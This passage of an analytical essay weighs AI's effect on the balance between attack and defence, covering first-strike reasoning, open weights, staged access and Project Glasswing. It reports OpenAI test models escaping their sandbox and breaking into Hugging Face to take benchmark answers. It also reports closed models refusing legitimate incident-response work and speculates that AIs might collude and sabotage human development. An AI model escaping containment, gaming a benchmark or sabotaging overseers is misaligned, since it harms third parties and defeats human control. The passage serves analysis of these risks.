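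Governments without an AGI might reason in the same way. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became militarily decisive. States that fear permanent subordination might therefore consider military action, even nuclear, before a rival reaches that point. *Who’s Driving?* (2025) warns that the mere perception of a rival's progress could lead to a pre-emptive strike. In the model, such a state values the coming peace at less than 10 because it expects its rival to dominate it. If it values that peace at only 3, striking is better whenever its chance of winning is above 25%, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

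### More holders, concealment and retaliation

Adding holders increases the chance that somebody strikes. Suppose each has an independent 3% chance of striking in a given period. With nine holders, each faces a 22% chance that at least one of the other eight strikes. With twelve holders, the chance is 28.5%, just enough to make striking worthwhile in the 60% case. With 100 holders, it is 95%. Broad access to self-improving AI could mean thousands of holders or more, and they would not all share the same values. Someone who values peace at 5 instead of 10 would strike a peaceful rival whenever the chance of winning was above 42%.

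But more holders can also make a strike harder to win. If an attacker has a 90% chance of beating each rival and must beat eight of them separately, it wins only 43% of the time, and striking is worth 5.2. This protection disappears if one method defeats every rival at once, as in Herd's scenario, where a hidden attacker grows until it is stronger than all the others combined. More holders therefore add to safety only if they can notice an attacker in time and act against it together.

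Concealment makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed, and it also prevents peaceful holders from proving that they are not preparing one. If inspectors could see every factory and data centre, r would fall for everyone. Where they can't, each holder has to guess whether the others are preparing to attack. But concealment can also protect the victim. If factories and copies of an AI are easy to hide, a peaceful holder can hide some of its own so that an attacker can't find and destroy them.

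Such a hidden reserve would let its holder retaliate after losing everything else. Suppose the first striker wins 90% of the time, but the victim then has a 50% chance of ruining the winner. The value of striking falls from 10.8 to 5.4, and striking is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival's strike exceeds 46%. The rival can do the same calculation, so it is also less likely to strike. Even a 10% chance of ruin lowers the value of striking to 9.7, below the value of a secure peace. The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked and can reach something the attacker cares about, and it does not deter an attacker who is willing to die.

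### If a first strike works, so should stopping the spread

One of Herd's readers saw a contradiction in his premises. If the first AGI is too weak to stop others from building more, a later attacker should also be too weak to defeat everyone. If an attacker can defeat everyone, the first holder could have used the same power to stop AGI from spreading.

Herd replied that an act can be possible and still be very difficult or bloody. Decent people may put it off until it would kill even more people, and someone worse may do it instead. He therefore agrees that the capability is the same in both cases, but thinks the cases differ in who is willing to use it.

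Timing could also resolve the contradiction. The first AGI may be too weak to stop rivals while it is alone, and become strong enough only after several have caught up. But if a leader becomes strong enough while it is still months ahead, it can choose whether to let others follow. Another reader pointed out that preventing rival AGIs for the foreseeable future may be much easier than controlling the world forever, so a leader might face that choice sooner. Herd has changed his mind and now thinks the first groups probably will act. If they do, self-improving AGI is less likely to spread, but the risk of war comes sooner, because the first group to act would be attacking other people's projects.

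### How far attack has the advantage

Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside biotechnology, because the defenders would also have AGI and far greater resources, and attack has rarely in history been so strong that defence was pointless. Herd answered that an attacker with self-copying factories can start small, grow exponentially in secret and overtake everyone. The reader replied that the defenders' resources can grow exponentially too.

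A simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose a hidden attacker starts with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubles them every month, while the others double theirs once a year. The attacker catches up in about 11 months. If the others also double every month, the attacker stays at a thousandth of their resources. If they notice after six months and then match its pace, it never gets beyond about 5%. The attacker's speed is therefore dangerous only while the others are slower, and they can start out slower if they detect the attacker early enough and then match its pace.

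Herd then clarified that he is concerned about who grows fastest. He argued that responsible people will hesitate to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into weapons factories, while a ruthless person will not. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, because releasing a lot of energy is far easier than building something that can withstand it, but he accepted that the true balance between attack and defence is unknown.

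His point about energy concerns what a single target can survive. A city cannot withstand a nuclear explosion, but a society whose people and factories are spread out may survive one. His point also does not show that a small group could secretly build enough weapons to destroy all those places. The calculation assumes that the attacker can double its resources every month without running short of materials or energy, and without others noticing the heat it gives off or the equipment it buys. Nobody has built a self-copying factory, so there is no evidence on how fast or how quietly one could grow.

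### The nuclear precedent

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them against another nuclear power. Herd offers this as a reason for hope, but says AGI may differ by allowing one side to win without being destroyed in return, and by spreading far more widely than nuclear weapons have. He thinks that if it spread unchecked, "teenagers and other malcontents" would eventually have self-improving AGI, and they may attack for no good reason.

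A reader replied that deterrence might become stronger as the number of holders grows. The reader argued that most holders want to survive, so they form a natural coalition against any aggressor and gain from cooperating in the meantime. The reader also objected to treating the situation as a one-time game, since real rivals meet repeatedly. Herd agreed that more nuclear powers might strengthen deterrence, because an attacker would face more possible retaliation. Neither point applies easily to Herd's own scenario, in which a successful attacker leaves nobody able to retaliate or play again.

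The nuclear record is also less reassuring than the absence of nuclear war suggests. Herd cites at least two close calls in which a person refused to launch although protocol required it. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. Tyre suggests that AI could learn to find those submarines, making them much less protected. He adds that very intelligent rivals might foresee this and never build the submarines. In the model, either outcome would make retaliation less likely and striking first more attractive.

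*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, goes further, arguing that AGI exceeds all nuclear precedents and that conventional military strategy therefore cannot contain it. This is a prediction about technology that does not yet exist in the form the article describes. The model suggests that one part of the older strategy would still apply. Striking first is much less attractive if the victim can reliably identify and punish the attacker, whether the weapon is a missile or an AI.

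### Bargains between well-advised rivals

The owners of very capable AI would also have very capable advisers. One of Herd's readers argued that if a struggle for total victory is likely to end in disaster, and a cooperative deal would be better for most of those involved, the AIs will tell their owners so unless ordered to be quiet. Herd hopes that such a deal exists but isn't sure.

Another reader pointed Herd to an essay by Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, on "paretotopian goal alignment". Herd describes the idea as dividing rapidly growing wealth fairly evenly, and agrees that this would reduce the urge to strike first. If AI makes everyone vastly richer, peace becomes more valuable, and total victory may add little that a rich person still wants. In the example above, raising the value of peace from 10 to 11 is enough to make waiting better than a strike that wins 90% of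 the time, provided the holder trusts its rival.

A deal that suits most holders of AGI can still fail if one rejects it. That holder's AI may recommend cooperation, but the same skill may make its owner more dangerous, since it can plan the attack if the owner insists. Herd therefore thinks such a bargain might work among a few holders, who could then jointly prevent AGI from spreading further. They would also need a way to check for cheating, because a promise to share the gains means little if a partner might be secretly building an army.

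### AI systems that avoid self-improvement

All of this assumes that AI systems will improve themselves when they can. Salib, a law professor, disputes that in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people. The successor may have different goals and may destroy its predecessor to achieve them. He uses "fearing" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

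His main example is an AI trained to make paper clips. Its training rewards it for bending metal into the right shape, so it may come to pursue bending for its own sake. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and pursue casting instead. The original would then lose its metal to a rival that does not bend anything. Copying the rewards does not prevent this, because the goals an AI learns can differ from the ones its training rewards.

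Experiments have produced such differences. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but it learned to gather every key it could. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning its successors with its own goals. Salib expects them to appear in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs. Competition might still push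 them to continue, as it does AI companies. But he thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people, for instance by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human attempts to build something better.

Salib accepts that people could still build superhuman AI themselves. He also excludes from his argument AI tools that have no model of their own goals and that people use to improve other AI. AI companies already use their models in AI research under human direction, so AI can improve without any AI choosing to improve itself.

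Salib's argument applies best to Byrnes's scenario, in which AIs pursue their own goals. It offers little reassurance in Herd's, where an AGI does what its owner wants and the owner orders it to improve itself. By Salib's reasoning, an AI that can align its successors has no reason to avoid improving itself. He considers a world where alignment is easy very safe, because people would solve it too and could build AI that serves human interests. Herd's argument starts in that world, with many AIs that each serve a different human's interests.

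## The argument that the balance holds and broad access protects

Cheap computers, the internet and gene sequencing gave small groups abilities that only governments and large organisations used to have. No small group has used them to bring down a country. People who favour broad access to AI expect that record to continue, because defenders will have the same models as attackers and far outnumber them.

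Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, sets out the historical case in his essay *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, using the example of computing, whose cost has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware still cause losses, but they don't threaten a large share of the online economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. Tabarrok asks what people in the 1970s would have predicted if they had known that by 2020 terrorists and lone psychopaths could carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had ever produced. They would probably have expected attackers to overrun the world's computers.

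He finds the same pattern in war and biology. War deaths per capita varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, but the frequency of biological attacks and the damage they do have not noticeably changed.

Tabarrok therefore predicts that AI will change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but will not enable small terrorist groups to take down the internet or destroy countries. He accepts that AI might cross some threshold that earlier technologies did not, but thinks anyone who claims this needs a lot of evidence.

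His critics doubt that these figures measure the balance. The death rate can stay flat while the advantage shifts between attackers and defenders. Castles favoured defenders until cannons could break their walls, and machine guns favoured defenders while killing huge numbers of people. Armies also adapted to deadlier weapons by fighting further apart, which the inhabitants of a city cannot do. A shortage of computing power did not hold hackers back before AI, because they had few ways to turn more of it into better attacks. Similarly, cheap sequencing lets people read a genome, but a biological attacker has to make, grow and spread an organism.

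An objection that matters more for small groups is that war deaths mostly reflect fighting between armies, and two armies can stay evenly matched while a lone attacker becomes far more dangerous. One critic points out that rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased how many people one attacker can kill in a given time.

### Why the balance might correct itself

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers from rivals and the police, so a tool that makes hacking easier also makes the hackers easier to hack. The need to defend restrains people who have something they want to keep, but it does little to restrain someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive.

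A more general explanation is that potential victims spend more on defence when attacks do more damage, and they can buy the same new tools as the attackers. Suppose a company's yearly losses from attacks, in millions of dollars, equal 100 divided by what it spends on defence. Its total cost is lowest when it spends $10 million and loses $10 million. If new tools make attackers four times as damaging, its losses at that level of spending rise to $40 million. It then does best to spend $20 million, which cuts its losses to $20 million. If the tools also make each dollar of defence four times as effective, it again does best to spend $10 million, and it loses $10 million.

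By Tabarrok's figures, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. He notes that this roughly matches the growth of the economy and the share of it that moved online. The stability he describes therefore came with rising spending on defense. Companies may also spend too little on security if most of the harm from an attack would fall on others, because they count only their own losses.

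Another critic compares attackers and defenders to foxes and rabbits. Foxes rarely eat every rabbit, because they starve as rabbits become scarce, and the rabbits recover. In a small closed habitat, though, one species often wipes out the other. The critic expects attackers and defenders to stay in balance as long as the advantage shifts slowly compared with how fast each side can adapt. A company that loses $40 million can rebuild its defences the following year, but a society may not get that chance if the first use of a new weapon kills most of its people.

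### Defence outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect defenders to cope if they put their defences in the right place. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that no model can reliably refuse harmful requests, because the harm depends on context the model lacks.

Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious email. The attacker might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts, and then to write a friendly message about the employee's hobby. Marketing staff make the same requests every day, and the steps become a crime only when the attacker's own software combines them. A model strict enough to refuse such requests would be useless to honest people, and giving it access to users' private data to judge their intentions would create a new security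 risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where an attack meets its target. Defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and operating systems that limit what an intruder can do. Defences against biological weapons include checks on people who buy dangerous materials, which work wherever the attacker got help.

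*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers fuzzers as a precedent. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

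Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the balance was briefly "completely upset" in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes faster, without governments having to restrict access to computers. The authors think AI could upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

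Their general strategy is resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. If a society relies on keeping a capability secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can leave it exposed. Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and help for defenders who adopt AI, would be useful however AI develops. The exceptions are open model releases and wide access for defenders, which they concede could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

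The strategy depends on many organisations acting in time. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments have done little so far, and that the US government is poor at the kind of coordination required. In their account of AI's economic effects, they also expect slow adoption because organisations must redesign their work and satisfy regulators, but they acknowledge that an attacker can skip these steps. If a criminal and a hospital could both get a new model on the same day, but the criminal starts using it within a week and the hospital takes three years, the criminal has almost three years' advantage.

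The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that adoption will be slow. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. That kind of adoption helps defenders who can act alone, such as a programmer checking her own code, but a doctor can't secure a hospital's network by herself. The paper's deeper objection is that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. If it does, past technologies will be a poor guide to how much time defenders have.

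### The case for open weights

Supporters of open-weight models want defenders to have models that no company can restrict or withdraw. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies made this case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA's copy of the letter lists 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was not among them.

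The signatories argue that open models let "a broad community of researchers and developers" examine how the models behave and develop safeguards for them. Open-source programmers often summarise this argument as "many eyes", meaning that the more people can examine something, the sooner one of them finds its faults. The signatories also say that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers use.

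Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure". Outsiders may not notice when such a model goes wrong, and everyone who depends on it suffers at once. They give the example of the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. This argument supports using a variety of models, because if most hospitals downloaded the same open model, they would share its weaknesses too.

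The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they think this does not justify a ban. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open models. The government had shown it was willing to intervene in June, when it used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after learning that someone had bypassed the cyber safeguards of one of them (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models.

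Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a reply from Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation, who said that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which also lets people fix them.

Open-source software is an imperfect comparison because its users have a stronger incentive to install fixes. An old, faulty program mainly endangers the person running it, whereas a model without safeguards may endanger other people, and an attacker will want to keep the old copy. Openness can therefore help honest users improve their models without making the dangerous copies safer.

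Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* presents both sides. Andrei Kucharavy, security lead for the Swiss open model Apertus, says that Apertus can find flaws, suggest repairs and analyse records of an attack, though it still has considerable limitations. He argues that openness makes a model's risks easier to control. Maxime Stauffer, director of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, considers open models largely beneficial for now but fears that their risks could outweigh their benefits as they become more capable. He wants a way to withdraw dangerous models, but none exists. The article also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models gave substantially more help with criminal activity once someone had removed their safeguards.

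### The Hugging Face incident

The best recent evidence for this side comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The system collected login credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring connected the warning signs and flagged the attack.

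The security team then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

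The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and kept the log and the stolen credentials in it inside the company. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," chief executive Clem Delangue told Forlini. His business depends on open models, but the incident is evidence for his claim.

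Some retellings credit GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. One opinion article, Wei (2026), is headlined *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. Hugging Face credits the model only with the forensic analysis. The company also says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

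On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were its own models. It had reduced their usual refusals and was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use.

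The incident does not show that defenders can beat a small group with a widely available model. The attacking models belonged to one of the world's richest AI laboratories and used a substantial amount of its computing power just to reach the internet. They were also not trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to destroy data might have done so before anyone noticed.

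Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, because it has AI engineers and the hardware to run a large model, which most schools and hospitals lack. OpenAI later admitted it to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might have avoided the refusals and managed without an open model, though it would have had to send its logs to another company.

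Kucharavy told Swissinfo that it was no coincidence that a closed laboratory was involved, and he blames poor supervision of such laboratories. The attack shows that keeping a model's weights private is not enough to contain it. But OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. If a model as capable as the one that broke into Hugging Face had open weights, a small group could run it with its refusals similarly reduced.

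### How much a clean record proves

No small group has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that pessimists fear, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because a long run of safe years is likely even when the danger is considerable. The table is based on the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons and a constant yearly risk.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe | Chance of surviving the next 100 years at the same hazard |
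|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% | 37% |
| 3% | 9% | 5% |

The clean record is strong evidence against a hazard of 3%. But it is only about twice as likely if the hazard is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so someone who considered those two equally plausible beforehand should still think there is about a one in three chance that the hazard is 1%. The record is even weaker evidence about a catastrophe that would end civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

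Past trends can also hide an approaching threshold. Suppose a weapon costs $10 million to make, and the groups that want one have at most $200,000 each. If the cost falls tenfold, to $1 million, none can afford it and the number of attacks stays at zero. If it falls tenfold again, to $100,000, many can. A count of attacks would show no change until then, so measuring how much money, skill and time a weapon requires gives earlier warning.

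No small group has ever built a nuclear weapon, because nuclear weapons are too hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the need for enriched uranium made nuclear controls somewhat enforceable, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They accept that AI may make it easier to learn how to carry out a biological attack, and they want governments to tighten controls on materials and equipment now.

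History therefore offers no evidence on the case that matters most to this argument, a weapon that could kill millions and that nearly anyone could obtain. Nobody knows whether defenders would have adapted to one in time. Nuclear and biological weapons could do that much harm, but they never spread to almost everyone. Computers did, but people could usually repair the harm that small groups did with them.

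## The argument for giving defenders capable AI first

People who want to give defenders a head start think dangerous AI capabilities will eventually reach almost everyone. They want governments and companies to build defences while only a few developers have those capabilities. Society coped when computers spread to almost everyone before anyone had planned a defence against hackers, but these people doubt that waiting would work against weapons that could kill millions.

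### Defensive acceleration

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The name plays on "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement to speed up technology in general. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm but wants people to favour technologies that are better for defence than for attack. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because he distrusts plans that give a small group great power and rely on it to act wisely.

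He divides defensive technologies into four kinds.

| Kind | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | Cities, supplies and infrastructure | Missile defence; power and internet connections that keep working in a war |
| Micro physical | Human bodies | Clean indoor air; faster vaccines |
| Cyber | Computers, where people can easily agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones; browsers that isolate each application |
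| Information | Public debate, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Notes that users attach to misleading posts |

Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure even more than they underrate missile defence. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify and that their effects can change over time.

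Bostrom proposed much stronger policing and global governance to protect a vulnerable world. Buterin wants attacks to fail more often so that governments need less of either. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Buterin's historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it survive with a weak central government.

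In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responds to AI safety researchers who told him that this would take too long. They argued that if superintelligence is only about six years away, somebody must also slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin suggests legal liability for the harm AI causes as a first step. It could fall on AI users, developers and service providers, and on the owner of any equipment that an AI hijacks to carry out a catastrophic attack. A hospital would then have a strong reason to secure its servers. But liability doesn't give a poor hospital the money to do so, and no hospital could pay for a catastrophe.

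### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with the pessimists that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such AI from spreading.

Her reason is that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. A government can keep track of the few companies that train the largest models. But to stop everyone from having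 a model that can help a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

Toner imagines that building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls have required treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is scarce.

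She would instead treat the spread of a capability as a deadline. The adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it is available to almost anyone. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and good forecasts let defenders start preparing before the capability appears. For example, suppose a capability appears at the frontier in January 2028 and would be available to almost anyone in January 2029. If developers delay open release by six months and forecasters see the capability coming six months early, defenders have two years to prepare instead of one.

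Defenders can use this time to build tools with the new models, but much of the work doesn't require AI. Toner's examples include training the staff of power and water companies, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She thought the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known pathogens.

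Toner's disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is partly about how long restrictions should last. She favours limited delays, and when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want only a year or two. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that try to take control themselves.

### Avoiding, withstanding and remedying harm

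Bernardi and colleagues ask what society can do if it can't change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. They describe a chain of events in which someone uses AI in a dangerous way, the attack achieves its first success, and wider damage follows. Each link offers a chance to intervene. In the case of terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through agreements that help countries prosecute cyberterrorists across borders.
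- Defence makes the attempt more likely to fail, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software.
- Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds, for instance through backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Avoidance lowers the chance that an actor attempts an attack, defence lowers the chance that the attempt works, and remedy lowers the chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe. If each measure halves the chance it targets, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe falls to an eighth of its original level. That would be enough for one decade in the earlier example, where the number of capable actors doubled every five years, but defenders would need the same reduction again in every later decade while the doubling continued.

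Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find possible measures, but do not judge how well particular ones would work. They want governments to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses and measure the results. They acknowledge that this can be very slow. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. To gain time, they recommend that AI companies release their most capable systems in stages, and that defenders use those systems to fix software flaws before weaker models that can exploit them become widespread.

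### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic began a large trial of this approach on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company withheld the model from public release and gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

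The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

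Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source software projects, which volunteers often maintain. By May, the model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

The next table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that quotes the company's public count. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

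| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws known to be fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled in just over five months, but the number still unfixed tripled. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the number of fixes could be higher. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic and the firms had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers, partly because they lacked the staff. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check.

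Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's records when its Glasswing project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. The ledger also contained 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

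The security expert Bruce Schneier is more dismissive in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they can't check. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers may already have had tools as good as the partners', which would make the head start much smaller than Anthropic believed.

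Anthropic's high confirmation rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Fixes are better evidence that the programme helped, although a fix protects only people who install it.

Companies repaired their own software much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning a company's own code, customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

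OpenAI has similar programmes, called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy the leading laboratories are converging on. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reports that OpenAI began testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected partners. There is much less public information about what OpenAI's partners have found and fixed than about what Glasswing's have, so its programmes add little evidence on whether staged access works.

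### Defenders left waiting

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026, bringing the total to roughly 200. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, about one in a thousand had access.

Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner fixes a widely used program, a small clinic elsewhere can install the fix without using Mythos. But the clinic still needs someone to install it, and perhaps nobody in the programme has checked software that a local contractor wrote for the clinic.

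The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Analytics Insight describes the countries as working closely with the United States. Governments elsewhere, including many poorer ones, have probably had to rely on repairs made by others.

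Outsiders also had to wait for advice. The first partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic only later let them share findings and good practice with other companies and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

Anthropic has since tried to share the model's output more widely than access to the model. In August, it began letting business customers scan their code with the newer Claude Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests repairs but doesn't let customers ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to put the model inside security products that hospitals and utilities already use. In October, the company opened a programme with three levels of access, and any security team can apply.

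These changes could reach many small defenders, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Axios argues that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which gives AI companies power over the whole industry. Buterin wanted to avoid this kind of concentrated power. Governments can also interrupt access. Anthropic had to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after export controls were lifted, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

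### More reports than maintainers can handle

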